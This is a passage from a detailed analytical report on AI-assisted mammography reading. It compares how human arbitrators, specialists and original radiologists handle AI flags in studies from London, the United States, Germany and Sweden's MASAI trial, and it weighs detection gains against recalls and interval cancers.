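| At the next screen | 235 | 30 (12.8%) | 13 (5.5%) | 80 (34.0%) | 19 (8.1%) |
| All | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 73 more of the later cancers than the human arm, but afterwards it was only ten ahead. It also recalled slightly fewer women (3.9% against 4.2%), so replacing the second reader did no visible harm, and the study met its formal goal of showing that the AI arm was not meaningfully worse.

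Studies that leave out the arbitrators can therefore mislead. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise detection by 18% to 20%, but they left out arbitration, in effect treating every flag as accepted. With real arbitrators the gain was under 3%, or nine women. Sharma and colleagues' simulation in effect assumed the opposite. Where the AI disagreed with the first reader and no arbitration was on file, they used the second reader's opinion, which in those cases always matched the first reader's. Any flag the AI raised against two agreeing readers was therefore automatically rejected. The London arbitrators came much closer to rejecting all such flags than to accepting them all.

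Even the gain of nine is within the range of ordinary human variation. In the human arm, the new arbitrators worked from the same two opinions as the original panels, but they cleared 26 women whose cancers the clinic had found and recalled 21 whose cancers surfaced only later. Replacing one human panel with another therefore changed the decision for 47 women with cancer, compared with the AI's net gain of nine. Study conditions may explain some of this, since nothing was at stake and the original paperwork was available only as a transcript.

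A decision to recall a woman also doesn't show that her cancer would have been found. Nobody examined these women again in 2016, and further tests that early might have shown nothing.

### Could the arbitrators tell which flags were right?

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Warren and colleagues weigh the two figures and judge that the arbitrators did very well. The result is less reassuring when the flags are split by when the cancer was found.

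| Whom the AI flagged | Flags | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Women whose cancer the clinic found at that screen | 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Women whose cancer surfaced later | 105 | 80 (76%) |
| Women with no cancer in the follow-up period | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

(The totals of 332 and 105 come from published percentages. Flags that led straight to recall because the first reader agreed count as accepted.)

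The arbitrators almost never overruled the AI when it flagged a cancer that the clinic had found. When the cancer surfaced later, they rejected about three in four of the AI's flags, roughly the same share as for healthy women.

The human arm shows the same pattern, so distrust of the software is probably not the explanation. The arbitrators overruled about 60% of the human readers' false alarms and 59% of their flags on later cancers (30 of 51), so they could not pick out the later cancers even when a colleague had raised the suspicion. This is partly because a cancer counts as "later" only if the original readers and arbitrators failed to find it, which means the recognisable ones are already in the first row.

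In Google's own account, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the 93 decisions as mistakes and call for research on building experts' trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. More trust on its own would be a poor remedy, because if the arbitrators had accepted all 2,400 of the flags they overruled, they would have recalled 25 healthy women for each extra woman with cancer, and the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to 9.2%.

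The arbitrators were also not clearly stricter with the AI than radiologists are with one another. About 4% of the AI flags they overruled were on women with cancer, but only a little over half of those marked the right spot, so roughly 2% of the overruled flags pointed to a real tumour. In Stockholm, 3.4% of the women whom radiologists recalled on a single colleague's flag turned out to have cancer.

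The figures also allow a rough forecast for the additional review. The 105 women in the middle row are mostly the kind it is meant to find, since ordinary double reading had not recalled them. The arbitrators accepted 25 of the 105 flags, or about 0.5 per 1,000 women screened, which is between the gains of 0.3 in Stockholm and 0.7 in Hungary's live phase. Accepting all 105 would have given 2.3 per 1,000. An additional reviewer might accept fewer flags than the London arbitrators did, because the reviewer would know that two colleagues had cleared the woman, and some of the recalls would find nothing. But the comparison suggests that the human decision limits what the design can achieve as much as the software does.

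### Why they rejected correct flags

For 84 of the 93 women, independent experts had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared. Warren and colleagues compared these places with the AI's marks:

- In 36 cases, the AI had marked the wrong place.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer but other spots too.
- The other four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another.

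The arbitrators are easiest to excuse for dismissing the 36 misplaced marks, since anyone who saw harmless tissue at the marked spot was right about that spot. Dismissing the 24 clean, correct marks is the hardest to excuse.

Warren and colleagues suggest that extra marks distracted the readers. The overruled cancer cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. But much of that difference repeats the first finding, because a mark in the wrong place counts as a false mark. Readers could have been distracted from a correct mark in at most the 20 cases with extra marks and perhaps in the four women with several cancers.

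Earlier mammograms mattered more. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, but for only about half of all arbitrations in the AI arm. The readers reported that the earlier images changed their decision in 66% of the cases that had them (the paper's discussion gives 71%), or about half of the 93. As in Aberdeen, an area that had not changed in three years seemed safe to the readers, who also knew that the AI had not used the older images.

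The AI also gave the arbitrators little information about its flags. It drew a box around each suspicious area but gave no reason and showed no score, so an area that barely passed the threshold looked the same as one far above it. The pairs were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, against 48% of all cases in the AI arm, although a reader who has just overruled a flag will naturally rate it badly. At the end of the study, 15 of the 21 readers who answered a survey "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications, and twelve that it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

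Some of the cancers may have been invisible to radiologists. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) covers 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. When radiologists re-examined the women's screening mammograms, they saw no abnormality in 69% of cases, even in hindsight. A better explanation from the AI cannot help much if a person can't see anything abnormal in the image.

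### Does a flag in the wrong place count as a detection?

O'Hare's Imperial College London press release, *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, reports that the AI detected 25% of interval cancers. That figure comes from Kelly and colleagues, who tested the AI on its own and counted any flag on a woman with cancer as a detection. Of those flags, 88% were in the correct breast and 58% were on the cancer itself. If only flags on the cancer itself are counted, the AI detected about 15% of interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues argue that studies should ideally score AI by location.

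Other software also sometimes marks the wrong place. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms. An AI system marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11.

For cancers that people can see, the problem is much smaller. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared Lunit's AI with 1,258 NHS readers on difficult test cases. When detections counted only if they were in the right place, the AI's sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 87.5%, and the average human reader's fell from 87.5% to 83.2%. So human readers also get credit for recalling women with cancer after marking the wrong place. The London comparison could not correct for this before arbitration, because the original readers had not marked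 their suspicions digitally. Some of the human arm's 51 early flags were probably misplaced too.

The case for counting misplaced flags is that a recall leads to more X-rays and an ultrasound, which may reveal a cancer nobody had pointed to. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. It followed 2,257 women whom radiologists in Münster, Germany, had recalled. Seven of them had only harmless spots marked for recall but were found to have cancer within two years. The follow-up tests found two of these cancers, and the other five were diagnosed later, as interval cancers. Four of those five had shown no sign on the mammogram, so perhaps there was nothing to find at the time. A recall for the wrong spot is evidently worth something, but much less than a recall for the right one.

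A flag in the wrong place may be more useful as a sign of the woman's future cancer risk than as a detection. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* tested four AI systems, one of them Google's, on 112,621 British mammograms that readers had cleared. The 4% of women with the highest scores from the best systems included about 20% of those who developed cancer over the next five years. The study tested risk scores rather than marks on the image, but its results suggest treating the two differently. A flag should count as a detection only if it is in the right place, while an unusually high score with no convincing spot could be a reason to offer an MRI or an earlier screen.

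### Better information for the arbitrators

Warren and colleagues propose several remedies, none of which they tested. Letting the AI compare a mammogram with earlier ones looks the most promising. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI did best at women's first screens, when the human readers had no earlier images either. It would have recalled 7.1% of these women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it detected slightly more cancers. At later screens it still detected the most cancers but also recalled the most women. Access to the older images would remove many false alarms, as it might have in Aberdeen, and would also take away one of the readers' main reasons for ignoring the AI. However, the software could learn the arbitrators' habit of dismissing cancers that grow slowly.

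Showing a score for each mark is easier, and some products already do it. In Münster, Kerschke and colleagues calculated that dropping every suspicious spot to which Transpara gave no score would have prevented 30% of the panel's false alarms, but would also have missed 17 of the 295 cancers that the panel had correctly recalled. They were testing whether scores could help dismiss human suspicions, whereas the London arbitrators needed help accepting the AI's. Scores might even give arbitrators another reason to dismiss the later cancers, which are so faint that they probably tend to score just above the threshold. The radiologists in Stockholm could see the AI's scores and still overruled 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised.

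Feedback would show readers how flags like the ones they overruled turned out. A live service would have to wait up to three years for the outcomes, but those of old mammograms are already known, and the 2,400 overruled London cases would make a good training set. Readers who learned only their overall success rate would find that they had been right to overrule 96% of the time, and might become quicker to dismiss flags. The training would therefore have to concentrate on cases where the AI correctly marked a visible cancer, alongside similar-looking false alarms. It is unknown whether readers can learn to tell the two apart.

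Newer software may not solve the problem by itself. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one, but both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers.

### Recall without a human decision

The most radical proposal is to recall women with the highest AI scores without arbitration. Warren and colleagues mention it as one option and cite Christian Leibig's German research. But according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, Leibig's team said its approach keeps final oversight with radiologists. A team led by Verboom went further, using past mammograms. Its scheme, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, lets the AI decide alone whenever it is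 confident, and two radiologists read only the rest.

The main benefit of direct recall would be less arbitration. It would also prevent arbitrators from dismissing correct flags, but it would probably help few of the 93 women, because the highest scores tend to go to obvious cancers. The London arbitrators already accepted 96% of the AI's flags on cancers that the clinic had found. Lowering the score threshold enough to include the later cancers would also include many of the 2,307 false alarms.

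In return, the service would give up its chance to stop a mistaken recall. A doctor would still examine the woman at the clinic and decide whether she needed a biopsy, but she would have had the worry and the extra X-rays before anyone checked whether the suspicious area was an old scar or had looked the same for years. The clinic also might not know what to look for, because Google's AI does not provide the reason that the NHS screening software requires for each recall, and its marks are sometimes in the wrong place.

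Human arbitrators also protect women when the AI's flag rate drifts. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two London services from late 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to make the threshold stricter. Arbitrating the extra flags takes up readers' time, but under direct recall some of those flags could have become extra recalls before anyone corrected the threshold.

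In the EDITH trial, people make the decision even when the AI gives a very high score. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN register, at least two people make the final decision about cancer. O'Hare reports that Fiona Gilbert, who helps lead EDITH and co-wrote both AIMS papers, expects the London findings to guide how the trial handles women whom the AI flags and a human would clear. As a modest safeguard, the panel could record why it overruled a very high score. This would take little time, leave the decision with people, and let researchers compare the panel's reasons with cancers found later.

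## The United States and Germany: letting the original radiologist decide

In Hungary and Aberdeen, someone who had not already read the mammogram judged the AI's flag. An American workflow and a German one instead return the flagged mammogram to the radiologist who cleared it. That radiologist already knows the case and is responsible for it, but can act on the flag only by reversing their own judgement.

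### SafeGuard Review

American radiologists normally read mammograms alone. SafeGuard Review brings in a second person for those that look most suspicious to AI. Its developer is DeepHealth, the RadNet subsidiary that took over Kheiron, and the workflow is at the heart of RadNet's Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection programme, according to Imaging Technology News (2025). Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, evaluated it at 109 sites in California, Delaware, Maryland and New York. Their study, ASSURE (AI-Supported Safeguard Review Evaluation), first appeared online in November 2025. The sites used three-dimensional mammograms, and the workflow had four steps:

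1. A radiologist reads the mammogram with AI software that rates it on a four-level scale of suspicion and draws boxes around suspicious areas.
2. If the radiologist clears the woman but the AI's score is above a set threshold, the mammogram goes to a breast imaging specialist. The practice's leaders choose these specialists for their experience and track record.
3. If the specialist finds nothing suspicious, the woman stays cleared.
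4. If the specialist agrees with the AI, the two radiologists discuss the case, and the first one makes the final decision.

A flag therefore leads to a recall only if both the specialist and the first radiologist agree. The specialist can dismiss the flag on their own, and the first radiologist can reject the specialist's advice.

| | Before (September 2021 to May 2022) | With the workflow (August to December 2022) |
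|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 370,692 | 208,891 |
| Additional reviews | None | 16,763 (8.0%) |
| Cancers found | 1,702 (4.6 per 1,000) | 1,166 (5.6 per 1,000) |
| Recalls | 39,091 (10.55%) | 23,278 (11.14%) |
| PPV of recall | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Detection rose by 22% and recalls by 6%. At the earlier rates, the radiologists would have found about 959 cancers in the second period and recalled about 22,030 women. They found 207 more cancers than that and recalled 1,250 more women, or six extra recalls per extra cancer, a somewhat worse ratio than in Hungary's live phase or Aberdeen. The gain of 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women equals Aberdeen's, but it may benefit each woman less, because most American women could return after a year, when the cancer could be found.

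The relative gain was similar for Black, Hispanic and white women and for women with dense and non-dense breasts, ranging from 20% to 23%.

### How much of the gain comes from the review?

The new AI also helped the first radiologist, who saw its rating and marks on every mammogram, including the 92% that never went to review. Before the change, radiologists had only an older type of computer-aided detection. Louis and colleagues state that they could not separate the effect of this help from that of the additional review. They also cite an earlier reader study of the same software, in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6% without any additional review.

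ASSURE also compared different women at different times, so anything else that changed during 2022 could have affected the result. The researchers limited this risk by including only radiologists who read in both periods. After they adjusted for the radiologist and for the women's age, ethnicity and breast density, the gain was 1.3 cancers per 1,000, with a wide plausible range of 0.4 to 2.2.

The share of cancers at each level of AI suspicion did not change between the periods. A review limited to high scores should mostly add high-scoring cancers, so this suggests that something other than the AI caused the increase. The evidence is weak, though, because if most cancers already scored high, 207 more would hardly shift the shares.

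The conference poster *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers* (Kim, Holt and colleagues, 2024) gives separate figures for the review at one community practice. The AI flagged 2,296 of the practice's 40,532 mammograms after the first radiologist had cleared them. The specialist thought that 130 of these might show a missed cancer, and 41 women turned out to have one. The practice found 219 cancers without the review, so the review raised detection by 19%, from 5.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 mammograms.

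Finding each extra cancer took 56 reviews, about half as many as in Hungary's live phase or Aberdeen, as one would expect when only one reader, rather than two, has cleared the mammogram. The specialist dismissed 94% of the flags, nearly the same share as the European reviewers did. Nine of the 41 cancers (22%) met the poster's definition of aggressive (spread to the lymph nodes, triple-negative or at least stage IIA). Among cancers found without the review, the share was 19%, but the difference is too small to mean much.

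The practice's gain of 1.0 per 1,000 matches the whole of ASSURE's, but the review probably doesn't account for all of ASSURE's gain. Kim and colleagues mention no AI marks for the first radiologist, and a radiologist who has such marks will probably catch some of the cancers that would otherwise be left for the review. If the 19% gain from the review and the 11% relative gain in sensitivity from the marks had both applied in full, detection in ASSURE would have risen by about 32%, not 22%. The two gains probably overlap, but nobody has measured by how much.

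The poster does not name the practice it studied. It covers July 2021 to June 2022, which includes all of ASSURE's "before" period. If the practice was one of the five in ASSURE, some mammograms in ASSURE's comparison group had already been through a review, and ASSURE understates the gain. This is conjecture, but the company could easily confirm it or rule it out.

### Who benefits from a specialist's advice

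General radiologists appear to have gained the most. In *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance*, McCabe, Louis and colleagues (2025) split almost the same set of mammograms by the first reader's training. The adjusted detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 per 1,000 for the 60 general radiologists, but only from 4.47 to 4.76 for the 35 specialists. The specialists' increase could be due to chance, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*.

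This counts against the idea that the women screened in late 2022 simply had more cancer, since both groups of radiologists should then have found more. It is also what we would expect if the workflow helped, because specialists have less to learn from AI marks or from another specialist. It doesn't show which helped the general radiologists, the AI marks or the specialists.

Their recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%. According to Hall, the researchers acknowledge that knowing about the review may have influenced radiologists' recall rates. A radiologist who expects a specialist to check the most suspicious cases might recall more women to avoid being corrected, or fewer because someone else is checking. If radiologists recalled more women for this reason, part of the gain came from the prospect of a review rather than the reviews themselves.

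Simone Schiaffino and Andrea Cozzi questioned the efficiency of SafeGuard Review in an editorial that accompanied the later journal version of this analysis. The question cannot be settled from the published figures, which do not separate the cancers found through the reviews from those found through the AI marks. If the reviews produced all of ASSURE's 207 extra cancers, each took 81 reviews. If the AI marks produced half of them, each of the rest took 162 reviews, more than in any of the European studies.

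Louis and colleagues argue that the workflow gives nearly the full benefit of double reading with less than a tenth of the added effort. They compare their 22% gain in detection with a 2004 article's estimate that double reading every mammogram raises detection by 11%. But the 22% includes the effect of the AI marks, which a practice could use with or without a second reader. A fair test would give the marks to every first reader and compare a specialist's review of the flagged 8% with a second reading of everything.

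All nine authors have ties to DeepHealth, seven as employees or shareholders and two as consultants. The data belong to the company, and outsiders cannot check them. The study has no figures on interval cancers or on the stage of the cancers found. A separate poster by Louis, Ng and colleagues (2025), *Large-Scale Deployment of a Multistage AI-Driven Workflow*, gives some information on tumour type. Invasive cancers made up 67.7% of the total before the change and 67.5% after it, and triple-negative cancers made up 9.4% and 9.8%. The workflow therefore seems to have found more cancers of every kind, not mainly the slow-growing ones, as in Gelsenkirchen.

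The software has also changed since 2022. In June 2026 the American regulator cleared a version that compares a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, which may mean fewer false alarms reach the specialist (DeepHealth, 2026).

### The German safety net

Germany's PRAIM study tested a simpler way of questioning a radiologist's decision. As soon as a reader marks a highly suspicious mammogram as normal, AI made by the Berlin company Vara shows the reader an alert, without involving a second person at that point. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one reader used the AI for 260,739 of them.

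Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, as German rules require. Vara's software sorts the mammograms in advance and tags more than half of them as "normal" in the reader's list. The reader sees no marks on the rest at first. If the reader then clears a mammogram that the AI rates as highly suspicious, an alert called the safety net highlights the suspicious area and prompts the reader to reconsider. If the reader accepts the alert, the case goes to the usual consensus discussion. If the reader rejects it, the case goes no further unless the other reader is suspicious.

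So the original reader in Germany can dismiss the AI's flag but can't recall the woman on their own. To accept the flag, the reader only has to think that colleagues should look at the mammogram, not that the woman has cancer. Readers may find this easier than reversing their own decision, though the study did not test this.

| Stage | Mammograms | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Read with AI by at least one radiologist | 260,739 | |
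| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Alert shown, because a reader had cleared the mammogram | 2,233 | 56% |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer found | 204 | 38% |

There was one cancer for every 11 alerts shown and every 2.7 recalls. For each cancer, the American community practice needed about five times as many reviews but at most 3.2 recalls. Of the 204 cancers, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ.

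The 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women, are the most that the alerts could have added to double reading, and the true number is probably lower. The paper goes too far in concluding that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. One reader's decision triggers the alert, and the published counts do not exclude women whom the other reader had already found suspicious. Those women would have gone to the consensus discussion anyway. Such cases must be fairly common, because second readers regularly catch cancers that the first missed.

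### When readers choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM also compared women for whom at least one radiologist used AI with women for whom neither did. The radiologists chose whether to use AI for each mammogram after seeing whether the AI had tagged it as normal, which skewed the comparison. According to Eisemann, Bunk and Katalinic in *PRAIM Studie*, some radiologists worked quickly through the "normal" mammograms in Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the others. The usual program often had better tools, such as zooming in on all four views at once, and made it easier to share marks with colleagues at the consensus discussion.

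As a result, the AI group contained more of the easy mammograms. The AI had tagged 59% of that group's mammograms as normal, compared with 53% of the control group's. The researchers had to abandon their original analysis and ran simulations to find a method that could correct the bias. They settled on one that weights each mammogram by how likely its pair of readers was to use the AI, given the AI's tag. A mammogram counts most if the pair was about equally likely to use the AI or not.

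| | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers per 1,000, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls per 1,000, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls per 1,000, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The weighting more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a rise in recalls into a slight fall. Some correction was clearly necessary, since the control group had more of the suspicious mammograms. The unweighted rise in recalls may come from radiologists who recall many women and also used the AI often. But the study's best-known result, more cancers detected without more recalls, depends on the weighting being right.

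The researchers tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect. The estimated change in detection was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −10% to +12%, so the test could have missed a remaining bias of several percentage points. The estimated gain of 18% also has a wide range, from 6% to 31%.

Even a correct estimate would not isolate the safety net's effect, because the AI group also had the "normal" tags. The median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged mammograms and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert, so the tags may have changed how carefully radiologists looked. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among the tagged mammograms in the AI group.

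More than half of the weighted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes overdiagnosis a greater concern than in ASSURE, where the share of invasive cancers stayed the same.

Vara funded PRAIM and took part in its design, interpretation and writing. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers. But unlike DeepHealth, the researchers published their anonymised data and analysis code, so others can test the weighting. Vara's *PRAIM* puts the company's share of German screening centres at 40%, so the results affect many women.

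### Do radiologists resist reversing themselves?

Readers in PRAIM changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts, while reviewers in Hungary and Aberdeen recalled 4% of the women flagged. The flags differed too much, as the next table shows, for this gap to be evidence that radiologists are more open to the AI when it questions their own decisions.

| Workflow | Who judges the flag | Flags reviewed, as a share of women screened | Flags that led to recall | Cancers per 100 flags |
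|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, live phase | One new reviewer | 7.4% | 4.0% | 0.9 |
| Aberdeen | Two or three new reviewers | 12.4% | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| American practice | A specialist, then the original reader | 5.7% | At most 5.7% | 1.8 |
| PRAIM | The original reader, then a consensus discussion | 0.9% | 24% | 9.1 |

PRAIM's threshold was much stricter, so its alerts were more likely to be right. Vara's AI also used earlier mammograms where they existed, and in many cases only one reader had cleared the woman. Any radiologist, whether new to the case or the original reader, would probably accept more of these flags. Still, the figures do show that radiologists will often reconsider when there is strong support for the AI's flag.

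The best evidence of reluctance to revise a reading comes from an experiment on X-rays of dogs. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 images. Some saw the AI's opinion together with the image. Others gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The second group rarely changed their answers. They agreed with the AI less often than the first group, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion.

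That last result matters when a radiologist handles an alert alone, because those least inclined to accept the AI's advice may also be the least inclined to ask anyone else. But the experiment supports the case for a new reviewer only indirectly, because it varied when radiologists saw the AI's opinion, not who made the final decision. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion first followed more of its good advice but also more of its mistakes, and their accuracy improved only slightly.

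Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists assessed lung scans before seeing the AI's results. After seeing them, they changed the nodules they had reported in 27 of 140 assessments, usually by adding one, but changed their follow-up advice in only 12. They were evidently willing to add a finding, though a new nodule does not always call for different advice.

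A new reviewer has no earlier decision to defend but can still be biased. In the mammogram experiment *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, radiologists' first estimates of the chance of cancer followed random numbers they had been given. Their final estimates stayed close to the first ones and had no detectable link to whether the woman had cancer. Since even random numbers had this effect, knowing that two respected colleagues have cleared the mammogram might too.

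### Speed, responsibility and a possible combination

Asking the original reader is quick, at least in the German version, because the mammogram is already open and nobody has to schedule a review or hold back the woman's result. Readers in PRAIM spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms that scored high enough for an alert, about a minute more than on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The extra minute overstates the time the alerts took, because the 99-second median includes mammograms that the reader found suspicious from the start, which take longer to write up. Reviewers in Aberdeen were often faster per case, but two or three of them had to review each flagged mammogram, and the AI flagged far more mammograms there.

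SafeGuard Review doesn't have this advantage. The specialist reads every flagged mammogram, just as an independent reviewer would, and must then discuss the suspicious ones with a colleague. At the community practice's rate, ASSURE's 16,763 reviews would have led to about 950 discussions. Letting the specialist decide alone would save the time spent on these discussions.

The argument for letting the original radiologist decide is that it makes clear who is responsible for the recall decision, because the same person makes it and signs the report. (A later section covers legal liability.) In Axente (2026), *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*, Christoph Lee, a co-author of ASSURE and a consultant to DeepHealth, praises the workflow for "keeping the interpreting radiologist's judgment at the center of every decision." But a general radiologist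 might find it hard to reject advice from a specialist whom the practice chose for an excellent record, which would effectively leave the decision to the specialist. Or the radiologist might reject the advice too often, out of pride or because the specialist's suspicion seems weak. Both possibilities are conjecture, because DeepHealth's researchers do not appear to have published how often the first radiologist turned down the advice. They must have the figure for the community practice, where the specialist raised 130 concerns and at least 41 led to a recall.

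A refusal is also less final in Germany, where a second radiologist reads the mammogram independently and can still send it to the consensus discussion. In the United States, the first radiologist's refusal normally stands until the next screen.

PRAIM's readers rejected 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues say they do not know whether these decisions spared women a needless recall or missed cancers, and they planned to follow the women for two to three years. The last screens took place in February 2023, so the follow-up data should now exist. If few of the women were later found to have cancer at the spot the AI highlighted, the original readers were mostly right to stand by their decisions.

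If many did, a screening service could keep the quick alert and send only the rejected alerts to an independent reviewer. At PRAIM's rates, this would add one review for every 226 women, or about 0.2% more readings. It would also be the most direct test of whether radiologists resist reversing themselves, especially if the reviewer also judged a sample of accepted alerts without knowing which had been accepted. If the reviewer often wanted to act on the rejected alerts, and found cancer when they did, that would show that the original reader should not make the final decision.

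## Sweden's MASAI trial: whether finding more cancers means fewer later

Nearly all the results so far count cancers found at screening. Finding an extra cancer helps a woman only if the earlier diagnosis improves her outcome. If the cancer was about to spread, early treatment may save her life or spare her harsher drugs. But she might have done just as well if she had felt a lump a year later or had the cancer found at her next screen. The cancer might also never have troubled her (overdiagnosis), in which case she has surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy, without benefit.

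Doctors cannot tell which of these has happened to a particular woman, because they treat the cancer once they find it. Researchers have to estimate overdiagnosis from whole populations, and their estimates range from 0% to over 50%, according to *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*.

### Why researchers count interval cancers

Around 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, and these tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Counting interval cancers avoids much of the problem of overdiagnosis. Finding a harmless growth raises the detection rate but does not lower the number of interval cancers, because the growth would never have caused symptoms. If that number falls, some of the extra cancers found must have been ones that would soon have caused symptoms.

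Finding more cancers at screening does not guarantee fewer interval cancers later. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, give the example of three-dimensional mammography, which finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers.

Fewer interval cancers may not mean fewer deaths. An earlier diagnosis does not save a woman whose cancer has already spread beyond cure, and it adds little for a woman whom later treatment would have cured. The interval cancer count also leaves out cancers that grow unnoticed until the next screen. In The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, calls the interval cancer rate a "surrogate measure", used because deaths take so long to count.

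In *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024) define a surrogate more strictly, as a measure that must improve for deaths to fall and whose improvement is enough to make them fall. Proving that a measure meets this definition takes several trials that count both the measure and deaths. Their leading candidate is the number of advanced cancers. They advise against using the number of early-stage cancers, because overdiagnosis alone can raise that number.

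Trials that count deaths last 5 to 15 years, and any AI system they tested would be long out of date by the end. Webb and colleagues treat updates to a proven test as a separate case. Bowel screening programmes, for example, switched to a better stool test without direct evidence that it prevented more deaths. It is reasonable to treat AI the same way, since mammography already reduces deaths and the AI only changes how people read the images. The argument is weaker if AI finds a different mix of cancers, as the slow-growing ones in Gelsenkirchen suggest it might.

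### What MASAI tested

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to double reading without AI or to reading with AI support. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial. Transpara, the software that the Gelsenkirchen unit also used, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, and two read the 7% that scored 10.

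The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after looking at the unmarked images. The researchers told them to recall women whose scores were in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI's design differs from that of the additional review. The AI assessed mammograms before anyone had cleared them, and more than nine in ten women had only one human reader. But MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in reading mammograms, and the studies of additional review had no randomised comparison group.

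Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, as Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The radiologists with AI support recalled 83 more women, but only seven more had a false alarm. The number of readings fell by 44% in both the interim analysis of 80,000 women and the full trial. Lång's team calculated that, at 50 mammograms an hour, this had saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work by the interim stage.

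The final results, in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, cover the two years after screening:

| | AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

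### Why a 12% fall is not a proven fall

The trial's main purpose was to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The worry was that dropping the second reader for most women would mean missing more cancers. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the AI method narrowly met the margin.

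The same confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it includes no change. Interval cancers occurred in 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. If the AI had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The best single estimate is a 12% fall, but the trial was far too small to confirm it. If the true fall were exactly 12%, a trial of this size would have only about a 13% chance of detecting it.

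The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

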